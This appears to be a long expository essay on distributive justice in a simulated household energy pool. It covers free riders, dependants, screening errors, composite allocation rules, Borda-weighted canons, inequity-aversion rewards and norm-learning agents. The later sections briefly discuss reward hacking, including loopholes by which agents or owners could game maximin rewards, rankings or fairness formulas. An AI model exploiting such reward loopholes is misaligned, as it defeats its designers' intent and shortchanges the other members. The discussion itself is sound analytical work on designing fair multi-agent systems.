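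Lister's test is whether D would contribute if it could. This is usually hard to establish for people, but the manager can at least experiment on software by giving D's program a simulated capacity of 30 units and seeing whether the program transfers them. C's program would not transfer them. But D's owners could replace the program on the day they installed real panels, so the norm should also require D to register any new capacity and contribute from it.

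How long the incapacity will last matters as well:

```
excused(X,R) :- certified(X,permanent,S), round(R), R >= S.
excused(X,R) :- certified(X,temporary,S), round(R), R >= S, R < S+10.
excused(X,R) :- joined(X,S), round(R), R >= S, R < S+3.
```

The first rule excuses a household like D starting in the round when the manager certifies that it cannot contribute. The second gives B ten rounds to repair its panels before it must apply again. The households also have to decide whether B should repay the help it receives in the meantime. A duty to repay is easier to justify for B than for D, which would only accumulate a debt it could never repay.

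Very short interruptions in contribution should not need a certificate. Van Schoelandt points out that hardly any society suspends people's claims of justice while they sleep, although sleepers contribute nothing. A household whose software is restarting is in a similar position.

The third rule gives newcomers three rounds to install their panels. This conflicts with the dues that discourage cheats from returning under new names, because those dues require a newcomer to contribute for a round before it receives anything. D could never meet this requirement, so it could never join. But if the norm exempts households without capacity, C can register several empty houses and claim a share for each.

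The norm therefore needs a separate test of membership, such as whether a physical cable runs to an occupied house. Vanderschraaf met a similar difficulty when he stopped requiring a contribution in his own theory. He worried that the theory might then extend justice too widely, to embryos and some nonhuman creatures.

### Guardians

In the provider-recipient game, an inactive recipient cannot reject an unfair offer and may be unable to report one. D could have the same problem in the pool if its software has failed or its residents are too ill to give instructions. It would then need a guardian, another agent with the power to make claims on its behalf.

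Some philosophers suggest that vulnerable people have a claim to protection because contributors love them. Eriksson objects that this claim lasts only as long as the love. A disabled child may outlive the parents, and not everyone has a partner or friend who could take their place. She also warns against making anyone's survival depend on keeping another person fond of them. A norm can avoid this by automatically appointing a guardian for every household that cannot act for itself, whether or not anyone volunteers.

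Van Schoelandt distinguishes giving benefits to vulnerable people from owing those benefits to them, and a programmer has to make the same distinction. If the manager owes 30 units to D's guardian, the guardian can waive the claim or take it along when it leaves the pool. If the manager owes them to D, the guardian can only collect them for D. In the Event Calculus, the second version might read:

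```
claim(G,X,R) initiates owed(X,R) = true at T
   ← guardian(X) = G holdsAt T
   ∧ excused(X,R) = true holdsAt T
```

The guardian G appears in the conditions, but the debt is to X.

None of D's neighbours is an ideal guardian. If D's 30 units went back into the pool, A, B and E would get 10 more units each, so each of them would gain by failing to claim on D's behalf. An outside guardian would not have this conflict of interest, but would also have less reason to notice that D's heating is off. The households could appoint an outsider and give every member the power to report a missed claim. The guardian also needs the power to appeal a refused claim, since D may not be able to do so.

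### Screening and the burden of proof

Someone must decide whether a household that claims it cannot contribute is in fact unable to. If D has to prove its inability, it must show that it has no hidden capacity, which is hard to do from a transfer log. It may have to pay for an inspection, and the households that most need to make such claims have the least to spare. If the manager has to prove that a claimant can contribute, C can keep its 30 units until an inspector finds them.

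Rawls thought it would be unwise in practice to withhold justice from anyone on the ground that they lacked the capacity for a sense of justice, because the risk to just institutions would be too great. A pool could apply similar caution by supplying every claimant until the manager decides on their claim. The manager can take units back from C's later shares or its battery if C's claim is false, but nobody can give D back a week of heating lost because a true claim was refused.

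Some decisions will be wrong no matter who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a large network of pools receives 100 claims, 20 from households that are unable to contribute and 80 from pretenders. A test gives the right answer for 90% of each group, so it admits 18 of the households in need and refuses 2, and it admits 8 of the pretenders and refuses 72. Pretenders therefore make up almost a third of the 26 successful claimants, even though the test is right nine times out of ten.

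Most tests produce a score, such as the gap between a household's output and that of similar households, and someone has to set the threshold for admission. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row of the table shows the test just described, and the strict and lenient rows are illustrative.

| Threshold | In need, refused | Pretenders admitted | Correct decisions |
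|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Strict | 6 | 2 | 92 |
| Middle | 2 | 8 | 90 |
| Lenient | 1 | 20 | 79 |
| Admit everyone | 0 | 80 | 20 |

An engineer who wants the most correct decisions would choose the strict threshold and leave six households in need without power. That choice treats the two errors as equally bad. Let *h* be how many times worse it is to refuse a household in need than to admit a pretender. The total harm at each threshold is

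*h* × (households in need refused) + (pretenders admitted)

The strict threshold gives 6*h* + 2 and the middle one gives 2*h* + 8, so the middle one is better if *h* is above 1.5. The lenient threshold becomes better when *h* is above 12, and admitting everyone becomes better above 60. Data about panels cannot determine *h*. The households have to decide how many undeserved shares they would accept to keep one house from freezing, and they should write that number into the norm where everyone can see it.

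An appeal can help more than a lower threshold. If everyone refused under the middle test takes a second, independent test of the same accuracy, an average of 0.2 households in need remain without help and 15.2 pretenders get in. Both figures are lower than under the lenient threshold. The second test must be independent because, if a faulty meter caused the first refusal, testing with the same meter will probably repeat it.

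Discouraging false claims also helps. If the threat of losing their hidden units deterred nine in ten pretenders, only eight would apply, and the middle test would admit fewer than one of them on average. But the manager should not treat every refused claim as a lie. With so few pretenders, about 2 in every 9 refused claimants would be needy households, and a penalty would punish them for being unable to prove their need.

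Repeated testing makes a wrongful refusal more likely. If D had to retake the 90% test every round, and each result were independent, it would have a 65% chance of being wrongly refused at least once in ten rounds. A permanent certificate avoids this, provided the manager reopens the case when new evidence appears, such as panels on D's roof.

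## Combining equality, need, desert and reciprocity when they conflict

After the manager certifies that D cannot contribute and C can, the households still have to weigh the remaining claims against each other. D has the largest need, A has contributed the most, and E is still waiting for B to return ten units. The table shows two composite rules, which each combine several kinds of claim.

| Household | Contribution | Need | Needs first | Refunds first |
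|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C (free rider) | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| D (dependant) | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| E | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 120 | 120 |

The needs-first rule meets the need of every household that gives what it can, which uses the whole pool. The refunds-first rule returns each contribution and gives the surplus of 20 units to D, which covers half of D's need. B, C and E get the same under both rules, so the rules differ only in whether 20 units go to A or to D.

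Someone who defends putting needs first can point out that A and D both gave all they could, and that 30 units already cover A's needs. Pitt and colleagues place such views in a family of theories concerned with the least advantaged, which includes Marxism and Rawls. Someone who defends putting refunds first will answer that joining a pool should not leave a household with less than it brought. This view is closer to Nozick, whom Pitt and colleagues place in the family of equity and desert. But the refund rule protects what A owns more than what A deserves. Anyone who thinks contribution creates desert would want A to have 60 units, including its share of the surplus.

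A can also leave. It would have 50 units alone, and the pool without it would fall to 60 units against needs of 90. Dividing those 60 in proportion to need gives B 20, D 26.7 and E 13.3. B would then do better alone, with 30. Once B leaves, E's 20 units earn no gain and E has to share them with D, so E leaves too. If the contributors care only about their own units, the rule meant to give D 40 units leaves it with nothing, whereas the refunds-first rule gives it 20.

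The refunds-first rule is only a little more stable. No contributor gains by staying, so any small inconvenience is a reason to leave. A, B and E could also form a pool without D and keep the surplus. Paying each of them one unit a round to stay would leave D with 17. But A's owners might stay under the needs-first rule because they think it is right or have little use for the extra 20 units.

### Priority, floors and weights

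Both rules use strict priority, meeting a lower-ranking claim only from what is left after the higher-ranking one is met. Strict priority is easy to program, but a lower-ranking claim may never count. Under needs first, the size of a household's contribution doesn't affect its share until the pool exceeds 120 units. If a better battery raised the pool to 150 and the manager divided the extra 30 units by contribution, A would receive 45, still less than it would have alone.

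A gentler method gives every household that does its part a floor and divides the rest by contribution:

share of *i* = *f* + (pool − *n* × *f*) × (contribution of *i* ÷ all contributions)

where *f* is the floor and *n* is the number of households that qualify for it. With four qualifying households and a floor of 10 units, A gets 50, B 34, D 10 and E 26. A's share works out at 60 − *f*, so 10 is the highest floor at which A gets back what it put in.

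The households could also take a weighted average of two complete divisions. If the needs-first division has weight *w* and the division by contribution has weight 1 − *w*, A gets 60 − 30*w* units. When *w* is one third, A gets 50 units, B gets 34, D gets 13.3 and E gets 22.7.

All these versions keep A at 50 units, but D gets 20 under refunds first, 13.3 under the weighted average and 10 under the floor, because the last two methods give part of the surplus to B and E. If the households want to help D as much as possible without making any contributor worse off than it would be alone, they should choose refunds first.

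Economists call a division a claims problem when the claims add up to more than there is to divide. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) deals with rules that combine an equal minimum with proportional shares. It also reviews earlier compromises, including William Thomson's weighted averages of proportional division and constrained equal awards, a rule that gives everyone the same amount up to the size of their claim. A rule is consistent if, after one claimant leaves with its share, applying the rule again to what is left gives the others the same shares as before. When there are more than two claimants, proportional division and constrained equal awards are both consistent, but mixtures of the two are not.

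Suppose all five households claim their needs, and the norm takes the simple average of the two rules. D gets 28.5 units and E gets 18. If D collects its share first and the norm then divides the remaining 91.5 units among the other four, E gets 18.3. The difference is small, but it makes the shares depend on the order of collection, so a household could gain by timing a request for recalculation. The norm should therefore fix all the shares in a single calculation.

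None of these rules accounts for the ten units B owes E. B receives exactly the 30 units it needs under both needs first and refunds first, so repaying E now would leave B ten short. Komter's *Idealized versus Real-Life Reciprocity* proposes assigning different kinds of reciprocity to different domains of life, and notes that people often return favours after a long delay. The households could follow both ideas by keeping the loan out of the pool's accounts and making it due when B next has more than it needs.

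Komter also warns that reciprocity can exclude people, because those who have little to give receive little in return. People who do receive help can feel uncomfortable if they can't return it. In a Dutch study of political refugees living in private homes, some guests felt that their hosts treated them like children, but a Serbian mother and daughter remembered gratefully that their host came up to the attic every Friday for a dinner they cooked. A norm that meets D's need might therefore also let D's residents do something in return, without making their power depend on it.

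### Rescher's canons and the Borda method

In 1966 Rescher listed seven grounds for claims, which he called canons. Various writers had treated one or another of them as the whole or the main part of distributive justice. Pitt, Busquets and Macbeth turned six of the canons into measures that a program can calculate in the LPG′ game, in which agents pool scarce resources and may cheat. Pitt and Mertzani list the measures.

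| Canon: treat people according to | Measure in the game | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Average allocation; how often the agent received anything; satisfaction | The lowest |
| Need | Average demand | The lowest |
| Productive contribution | Average amount provided | The highest |
| Effort and sacrifice | Rounds spent in the group | The most |
| Socially useful services | Rounds spent as head of the group | The most |
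| Supply and demand | Rounds in which the agent took exactly its allocation | The most |
| Ability, merit or achievement | Not used | – |

Rescher argued that each canon is inadequate by itself, just as equality, need and contribution each proved inadequate in the pool. He proposed instead to treat people according to their legitimate claims, which can be positive or negative. Someone then has to establish which claims are legitimate in each case, how to accommodate several at once, and how to reconcile them when they conflict.

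In the algorithm, each canon acts as a voter in a Borda count. It ranks all the agents, and with *n* agents the first gets *n* points, the next *n* − 1, and the last 1. The program multiplies the points by the canon's weight and adds them up:

score of agent *i* = Σ (weight of canon × points that the canon gives to *i*)

The agents then queue in order of their scores, and the head of the group meets each agent's full demand until the pool is empty.

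Pitt and Mertzani work through a case with three agents and three canons.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from canon 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Points from canon 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Points from canon 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score with equal weights of ⅓ | 1.67 | 2 | 2.33 |

Agent 3 is at the front of the queue, followed by agent 2 and agent 1. After the round, the agents vote on the canons. Each agent ranks the canons by how many points it received under each, giving 3 votes to the first, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. Tied canons split the votes for their places equally. Agent 1 gives 3 votes to canon 1 and 1.5 to each of the others. Agent 2 gives the three canons 1, 3 and 2 votes, and agent 3 gives them 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The totals for canons 1, 2 and 3 are 5.5, 6 and 6.5. The average is 6, so canon 1 loses weight, canon 2 keeps the same weight and canon 3 gains weight.

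Here the vote favours the agent already ahead. If a tenth of canon 1's weight moves to canon 3, agent 3's score rises to 2.37 and agent 1's falls to 1.60. In a longer game the equality canon counteracts this, because an agent that has received a lot drops in that canon's ranking.

The five households could use the same method. The next table ranks them by actual need (largest first), by contribution, and by whether they delivered all they could. Tied households share the points. The weights are equal, so each household's total is the sum of its points.

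| Household | Need | Contribution | Delivered all it could | Total | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 30 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 30 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 10 | 40 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 20 |

C comes last, and the other four demands add up to 120, so this version reproduces the needs-first rule.

The measures from the simulations would give a very different result. They rank the agent with the smallest average demand first for need. *A Comparative Analysis of Fairness and Satisfaction in Multi-Agent Resource Allocation* (2025) explains that this makes sense if all agents need similar amounts over time, and that it encourages them to report their demands accurately. But D always needs more than the others, so it would rank last for need. The compliance measure, which counts only whether agents took more than their allocation,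 would not separate C from the rest. C would then have 7.5 points and receive its full 30 units, while D would have 5.5 points and receive only the last 10 units.

A Borda count also discards amounts. A gets 5 points for contributing 50 units and would get the same for 31. *A Comparative Analysis* treats this as a strength, because one extreme figure cannot dominate the result. In the pool, discarding amounts makes the queue sensitive to small differences, since half a point can decide who goes without.

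### What the simulations found

Pitt and colleagues simulated many rounds of LPG′ with randomly generated agents, some compliant and some not. Three of the program's eight ranking functions were for equality, so equality began with three eighths of the weight if all weights started equal. The agents changed the weights by voting, and the experiments compared this method with fixed weights, random allocation and rationing in equal shares.

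For each agent, the total received was divided by the total demanded, and fairness was measured by the Gini index of these ratios. The index is half the average gap between the ratios of two agents drawn at random, divided by the mean ratio. It is 0 when all the ratios are equal and approaches 1 when one agent in a large group receives everything.

Voting on the weights gave fairer totals by this measure than rationing or fixed weights. It was also the only method that produced a lasting group in which compliant agents did well, and compliant agents preferred to join groups that used it. The accumulated totals became very equal even though single rounds were often quite unequal.

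As a simplified example, suppose five households each need 30 units per round and the pool holds 120 each round. The manager meets four households' demands in full and gives the fifth nothing, so the Gini index for each round is 0.2. If the households take turns going without, each has received 120 of the 150 units it needed after five rounds, and the Gini index for the totals is 0.

Rationing would give each of these households 24 units in every round, so the index would stay at 0. It does badly in the simulations partly because agents in LPG′ leave after repeatedly getting less than they demanded. Under rationing, all five households would eventually leave, whereas under the queue only one household per round gets less than it demanded. Real households might well prefer 24 units every evening to 30 on four evenings and none on the fifth, especially a household that runs a ventilator.

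The Gini index measures fairness as equality. A division that meets 80% of each person's needs, including C's, gets a perfect score. The needs-first rule scores 0.2 because the index counts C's empty share as an inequality like any other. A household that believes in desert would have no reason to accept that ranking.

*A Comparative Analysis* repeated the approach with 50 agents over 100 rounds and enough resources to meet 75% of demand. Its weights changed in response to measures such as unmet need, without any vote. The Gini index was 0.22 with changing weights and 0.35 with fixed weights. The simulation also compared the Borda method with K-means clustering, which groups similar agents and divides resources between the groups. Agents' average satisfaction was about 0.6 under Borda and less than 0.4 under K-means, but K-means had a higher "fairness ratio". That ratio is the average allocation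 divided by the average demand. It would be the same if one agent took everything, so it is little evidence that K-means divides resources more evenly.

These populations are also easier to govern than real ones. Pitt and colleagues' agents cheat with a given probability, but they are not designed to exploit the rankings. An owner who knew the rules could leave an idle machine in the pool to collect effort points, or keep volunteering as head. *A Comparative Analysis* argues that exaggerating need would backfire because a high average demand lowers an agent's rank. In its simulation, however, higher demand earned a higher rank. This rewards exaggeration, and owners of real software would look for such mismatches.

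### Compensation and reward

Giving each canon a weight assumes that their claims can be added together. Economists have found a deeper conflict between two parts of what looks like a single idea: people should bear the consequences of their choices but not of their luck. *Redistribution and compensation* (Fleurbaey and Bossert, 1996) studies ways of redistributing income that remove the effects of irrelevant characteristics and preserve those of relevant ones.

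*Responsibility and redistribution* (Tungodden, 2001) gives a numerical example in which talent depends on luck and effort depends on choice. Incomes before tax are as follows.

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| High talent | 100 | 20 |
| Low talent | 70 | 0 |

The principle of compensation requires that people who make the same effort end up with the same income. The principle of reward requires that people with the same talent pay the same tax or receive the same benefit, so that redistribution does not change the income differences that result from their effort.

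Suppose one person is in each cell. Compensation gives both hard workers the same income, *x*, and both others the same income, *y*. Reward requires *x* − *y* to be 100 − 20 = 80 for the two talented people but 70 − 0 = 70 for the other two, so no pair of incomes satisfies both principles. Bossert showed in 1995 that the principles are compatible only if effort adds the same amount to everyone's income, whatever their talent (explained in Bosmans and Öztürk, 2021, *Equality and responsibility*). If the hard worker with low talent earned 80 instead of 70, for example, *x* = 90 and *y* = 10 would satisfy both.

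Bosmans and Öztürk analyse several compromises. The average egalitarian equivalent mechanism fully preserves compensation. It pays each person what their level of effort would earn on average across everyone's talents, then adjusts all incomes by the same amount to balance the budget. The average conditionally egalitarian mechanism fully preserves reward. It takes each person's own income, subtracts what the group would earn on average with that person's talent, and adds the same amount for everyone to balance the budget.

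| | Before | Compensation in full | Reward in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| High talent, high effort | 100 | 85 | 87.5 |
| High talent, low effort | 20 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Low talent, high effort | 70 | 85 | 82.5 |
| Low talent, low effort | 0 | 10 | 12.5 |

With full compensation, effort is worth 75 to everyone, so the talented gain less from it than before and the others gain more. Full reward takes the same 12.5 from both talented people. This is too little from the hard worker, who still has 5 more than the other hard worker, and too much from the low-effort person, who ends up with 5 less than the other low-effort person.

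Full reward does meet a weaker version of compensation, because the two talent groups now have the same average income of 47.5. Bosmans and Öztürk point out that comparing group averages can mislead. One group may have a lower average only because it contains fewer hard workers, which would not be a sign of unequal opportunity.

The conflict is unavoidable in the pool because a household's contribution is its capacity multiplied by its effort. Full effort adds 50 units with a roof like A's and 20 with a roof like E's, so no single bonus for effort can match both increases. For D, effort adds nothing. The households cannot observe an effort score for D, so they chose one, and under full compensation what D receives depends on that choice.

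### Maximin and Rawls's reading of reciprocity

The two-by-two case assumes that people work just as hard after redistribution as before. Rawls's difference principle drops that assumption. It allows inequalities in income and wealth, including those that encourage people to produce more, up to the point where the least advantaged are as well off as possible. People often call it maximin because it maximises the smallest share. Some designers train agents to follow it.

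In his late work Rawls defended the principle as one of reciprocity, as Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains. This is a different idea from returning a favour. Rawls meant that everyone should benefit compared with an equal division, and that the better-off should not gain at the expense of the worse-off. A small example shows how his argument works:

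| Scheme | Better-off | Worse-off | Average (groups of equal size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Moderate incentives | 40 | 32 | 36 |
| Strong incentives | 60 | 28 | 44 |

Both groups gain when they move from equal division to moderate incentives. Strong incentives would give the better-off 20 more and the worse-off 4 less, so Rawls says they should stop at moderate incentives.

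Otsuka objects that this depends on the order in which the schemes are compared. Strong incentives also leave both groups better off than equal division. If the parties compared those two first and then started from strong incentives, moving to moderate incentives would seem to impose a loss on the better-off. The schemes differ only in how much they tax and transfer, and Otsuka sees no reason to start with the higher taxes. He accepts the difference principle but thinks it needs a different justification, based on how particular people fare compared with how they could have fared.

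In the pool, the best rule under maximin depends on how A, B and E behave. The worst-off household here is the one with the smallest share of its need met, counting the 30 units that C kept. If A, B and E contribute regardless of what they receive in return, the needs-first rule is best because it meets every household's need. If each of them leaves as soon as it gets less than it would have alone, the manager has only the surplus to give away. The refunds-first rule is then best, and the worst-off household is D, with half of its need met. Maximin can therefore justify either composite rule, given different assumptions about the contributors.

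This gives A an incentive to say it will leave even if it wouldn't. Rawls denied that people's bargaining power, including what they gain from their natural abilities, is a basis for political justice. He also distinguished between measuring benefits against equality and measuring them against whatever people happen to hold. Refunds first uses the second baseline, since it starts from what each roof produces. A household that accepts Rawls's view could still pay A 50 units to protect D, but it would regard the payment as a concession rather than A's due.

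### Who sets the weights

Ostrom's third principle for lasting commons is that the people affected by the rules should take part in changing them. Pitt and Mertzani present the vote on the canons as an application of this principle. If the five households voted this way on the three rankings in their table, A and B would rank contribution first, C and D would rank need first, and E would rank delivering all one can first. Contribution would get 11 points, delivering all one can 10, and need 9. The weight of need would then fall each round as long as the rankings stayed the same.

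This makes no difference with 120 units in the pool, because C remains last, but it would with 100. At the original weights, A, B and D would then receive their full needs and E would get nothing. Once need lost all its weight, E would be ahead of D in the queue, and D would receive 20 units instead of 40. C would have had the same vote as everyone else despite contributing nothing.

Whether such a result is made just by the vote depends on what one thinks a procedure can do. Rawls distinguished three cases, which Pitt and colleagues summarise. In perfect procedural justice, an independent standard defines the right outcome, and some procedure is certain to reach it. In imperfect procedural justice, there is such a standard but no procedure is certain to meet it, as in a criminal trial that may convict an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, there is no standard apart from the procedure,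 so whatever a fair procedure produces is fair.

If the households think it would be wrong to leave D without heating however they voted, they already have a standard independent of the vote. The vote is then at best an imperfect procedure, and D can say the result is unjust even though everyone took part. The households may have no such standard for the smaller question of whether contribution should have a weight of 0.3 or 0.4, so a fair vote could settle it. It would therefore make sense to guarantee D's minimum outside the vote and let the members vote on the rest.

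Participation can still matter when the result is wrong. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked why people should comply with a judgment they believe is mistaken, given that no procedure is perfectly accurate. His answer combines a principle of accuracy with a principle of participation, which requires adequate involvement in the decision. Having participated could give A a reason to accept a weight it voted against, though it would not show that the weight was right.

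The algorithm's votes are a weak form of participation. Each ballot is determined by how many points each canon gave the agent, so it reflects the agent's interest rather than a view about justice. A's owners might think that need should come first, but their software would still vote for contribution. To take part themselves, the households would have to tell their software how to vote or set the weights directly. Pitt and Mertzani recognise part of the problem. They call the method fair if everyone agrees on the legitimate claims and how to adapt them, and they add that fairness is also a subjective experience.

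If agents vote on the weights every round, they can see which canon favours them, which they couldn't do if they chose the weights before anyone knew whose panels would work. Voting every round also takes time and resources. In *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations*, Scott, Mertzani and colleagues (2024) study agents that share a bicycle with many seats. The riders spend energy pedalling towards boxes of supplies, and must keep agreeing on where to go and how to divide what they find. To reduce discussion, they can adopt a social contract, a set of rules that eliminates options in advance. If the rules leave only one option, the riders don't need to discuss it. Scott and colleagues conclude that self-organising agents need some awareness of their own limits and of the value of compromise.

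The riders can also decide which of their rules are open to change, and what procedure would make a fixed rule changeable. *Knowledge Management for Self-Organised Resource Allocation* describes letting members modify rules to suit changing values as a fundamental dilemma for system design. The pool may fail if its weights stay fixed when its members or batteries change, but if every rule is open to revision, members can vote away D's minimum. Requiring the consent of D or its guardian would prevent this only if the households also stopped a majority from repealing that requirement.

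## Getting agents to follow the norm, and testing that they do

Protecting D's minimum from repeal only helps if the households' software follows the norm. An outside supervisor can block or penalise breaches, or a designer can train agents with a reward function that rewards fairness. If an agent is built on a language model, the designer can also give it the norm in words, as instructions or through further training. Each method fails in a different way, so a pool may need more than one, along with tests that expose the failures.

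### Supervisors

A supervisor can intervene between an agent's decision and its effect. According to the Journal of Applied Logics survey, the supervisor can ignore a forbidden action or undo the result, but only if it controls the action's effects. The joint battery, for example, cannot recover the 30 units that C kept and has already used.

Designers can also put the supervisor inside the agent. Neufeld and colleagues did this in 2022 with deontic logic. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) reviews their work along with other earlier approaches. A simple internal supervisor removes every action that would break the norm, and the agent then chooses the remaining action with the highest reward.

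Sometimes the supervisor blocks every action available to an agent. Suppose one rule requires E to deliver its full 20 units and another forbids cutting off medical equipment. If E can deliver only by switching off the ventilator, the supervisor blocks both delivering and holding back. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stands still because every direction risks breaking one of its laws, and cites experimental evidence of deadlocks in real robots. The supervisor therefore needs a ranking of the rules. Fining breaches instead of blocking them avoids the deadlock, but an agent that only maximises its own units will break a rule whenever it gains more than the fine.

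A supervisor also protects only what its designer thought to check. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let language-model agents write laws for a simulated fishery as short Python programs. Before each vote, a checker runs the proposed law on a copy of the fishery and rejects it if the members' accounts and the treasury no longer balance. It repeats the check every round after the law passes. But it allows laws that expel a member, as long as the accounts still balance.

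### Rewards for fairness

The best-known formula for building a concern with fairness into what an agent maximises comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999. They called the concern inequity aversion:

utility of *i* = *x*ᵢ − [α ÷ (*n* − 1)] × Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − [β ÷ (*n* − 1)] × Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

Here *x* is what each of the *n* agents ends up with, and both sums run over the other agents. The weight α applies to gaps with agents that have more, and β to gaps with agents that have less. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1 and no larger than α, so a gap lowers an agent's utility at least as much when the agent is behind as when it is ahead.

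If shares are equal and C holds back, C ends with 54 units and the other four agents with 24 each, so C is 30 ahead of each of them. With a β of 0.8, C's utility is then 54 − (0.8 ÷ 4) × 120 = 30. If C contributes instead, all five have 31.2 units and C's utility is also 31.2, so it contributes. With a β of 0.7, holding back would give C a utility of 33, so it would hold back. The threshold is 0.76, which is also the fine per withheld unit that would deter C, because β lowers C's utility as a fine would.

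C can satisfy the formula without being fair. If *x* counts only units from the pool, C has 24 like everyone else, so the penalty is zero despite the 30 units in C's own battery.

Counting everything doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the manager withholds C's share and gives the other four agents 30 units each. C kept 30, so all five have the same amount and there are no gaps. Yet C gave nothing, D is 10 units short of its need, and E has 10 more than it needs. Moving those 10 units from E to D would create gaps and lower the utility of A, B, C and E. With β at 0.8, even D's utility would not rise, because a penalty of 10 would cancel its 10 extra units.

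A high β can also make waste attractive. Suppose C has held back and the round has closed, so it can no longer contribute. With β = 1.2, its utility is 54 − 36 = 18. If it discharges 30 units into the ground, it is left with 24, the same as the others, and its utility rises to 24.

Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, use a one-sided version that they call guilt. It applies to vehicles at a simulated junction and compares the total costs each has borne so far:

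guilt of *i* towards *j* = β × max(cost of *j* − cost of *i* − *c*, 0)

where *c* is the inequality that an agent tolerates. If *j* has waited 20 minutes, *i* has waited 3, *c* is 5 and β is 0.5, the guilt is 6. Each time *i* insists on its right of way, it subtracts its guilt from the value of doing so, until giving way is worth more. Running totals suit the pool too, because they reveal a household that loses out a little every round. Mashayekhi and colleagues report that their method can improve both fairness and total benefit in simulation. They assume that agents know one another's costs, however, and a household that could exaggerate its costs would get priority it had not earned.

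Fairness between two partners raises similar problems. Tennant and colleagues recommend combining learning with explicit moral principles, since fixed rules miss cases and pure learners may exploit a badly specified reward, which computer scientists call reward hacking. One approach in their survey gives agents in social dilemmas a reward based on a moral theory. In the game where B and E get 3 each for mutual help, 1 each for mutual refusal, and 5 and 0 when only one helps, the choice of theory matters a great deal:

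- A utilitarian reward adds the two payoffs, giving 6 for mutual help, 5 when one helps and 2 when neither does. Helping always raises the total, so the agent helps even a partner that never helps back.
- An equality reward could be 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their sum. Mutual help scores 1, but so does mutual refusal.
- A duty-based reward could deduct points for refusing a partner that helped in the previous round. The deduction has to exceed 2, which is what the agent gains by refusing. Nothing in this reward encourages two agents that have stopped helping to start again.

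### Agents trained on maximin

Woodgate and colleagues turned Rawls's maximin into a reward and tested it on four agents that gather berries on a grid. The agents can eat berries or throw them to each other. In one version, each agent can harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others. An agent's well-being is how long it could survive on its health and the berries it carries.

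A maximin agent's reward rose by 0.4 if its action improved the well-being of whoever was worst off, and fell by 0.4 if it could have done so but did something else. The comparison agents had no such term, so to keep the comparison fair, they earned 1.0 for finding or eating a berry, while the maximin agents earned 0.8. Both kinds earned 0.5 for throwing one.

Each agent also records its habits as if-then rules, and a habit counts as a norm once 90% of the agents share it, which in a group of four means all of them. Under one norm that emerged, an agent with high health and a medium number of berries throws a berry when a neighbour is doing badly. The table gives average results for the allotments over 2,000 test runs of up to 50 steps.

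| Measure | Comparison agents | Maximin agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by one agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The largest effect was on the lowest well-being, which is the quantity the reward is based on. The difference in the fewest berries eaten was not statistically significant, and the effect on survival was negligible.

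The reward has a loophole because it depends on whether the minimum rises, not on how far. If D remained the worst off throughout, an agent could earn 4 points by sending it ten units one at a time, but only 0.4 by sending them together. A free rider that stopped foraging could also exploit the reward, because it would soon be the worst off and the others would earn points for feeding it. Woodgate and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this, because all the agents in a run learned by the same method.

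Woodgate (2025) reports in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that agents combining several ethical principles formed fairer and more sustainable groups than agents following only one. For the pool, that might mean adding a term for contribution, so that the worst-off member gets help only if it contributes its share.

### Inferring the norm from conduct

A newcomer might also learn the norm by watching others. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that assume everyone else follows the same norms and estimate which norms best explain the behavior they see.

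The pool shows how such an estimate can go wrong. Suppose a newcomer gives even odds to the norm "every member contributes". It expects each member to contribute 95% of the time if the norm exists and 50% of the time if it doesn't. In the first round, A, B and E contribute and C and D do not. The odds become

(0.95 ÷ 0.5)³ × (0.05 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 0.07 to 1

so the newcomer is now 94% sure that there is no such norm. If it knows that D has no capacity and considers "every member that can contributes" instead, D drops out of the calculation and the probability of the norm is 41%. One free rider is still enough to make the norm look doubtful.

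In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents in a simulated orchard for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. With five norms in force, it found 83% of them on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, so it adopted about nine spurious norms along with four real ones. Some of the spurious norms overlapped with real ones, and others described situations that the agents merely happened to avoid, such as moving while the river was very dirty.

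The learner did poorly on a duty that was hard to fulfil, which required farmers to catch up with the agent that cleaned the river and pay it. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this duty was only 0.4, and it often concluded that no such duty existed. In another experiment, newcomers gradually replaced older agents. A prohibition on overharvesting persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group lost its duties even when agents lived for 600 steps.

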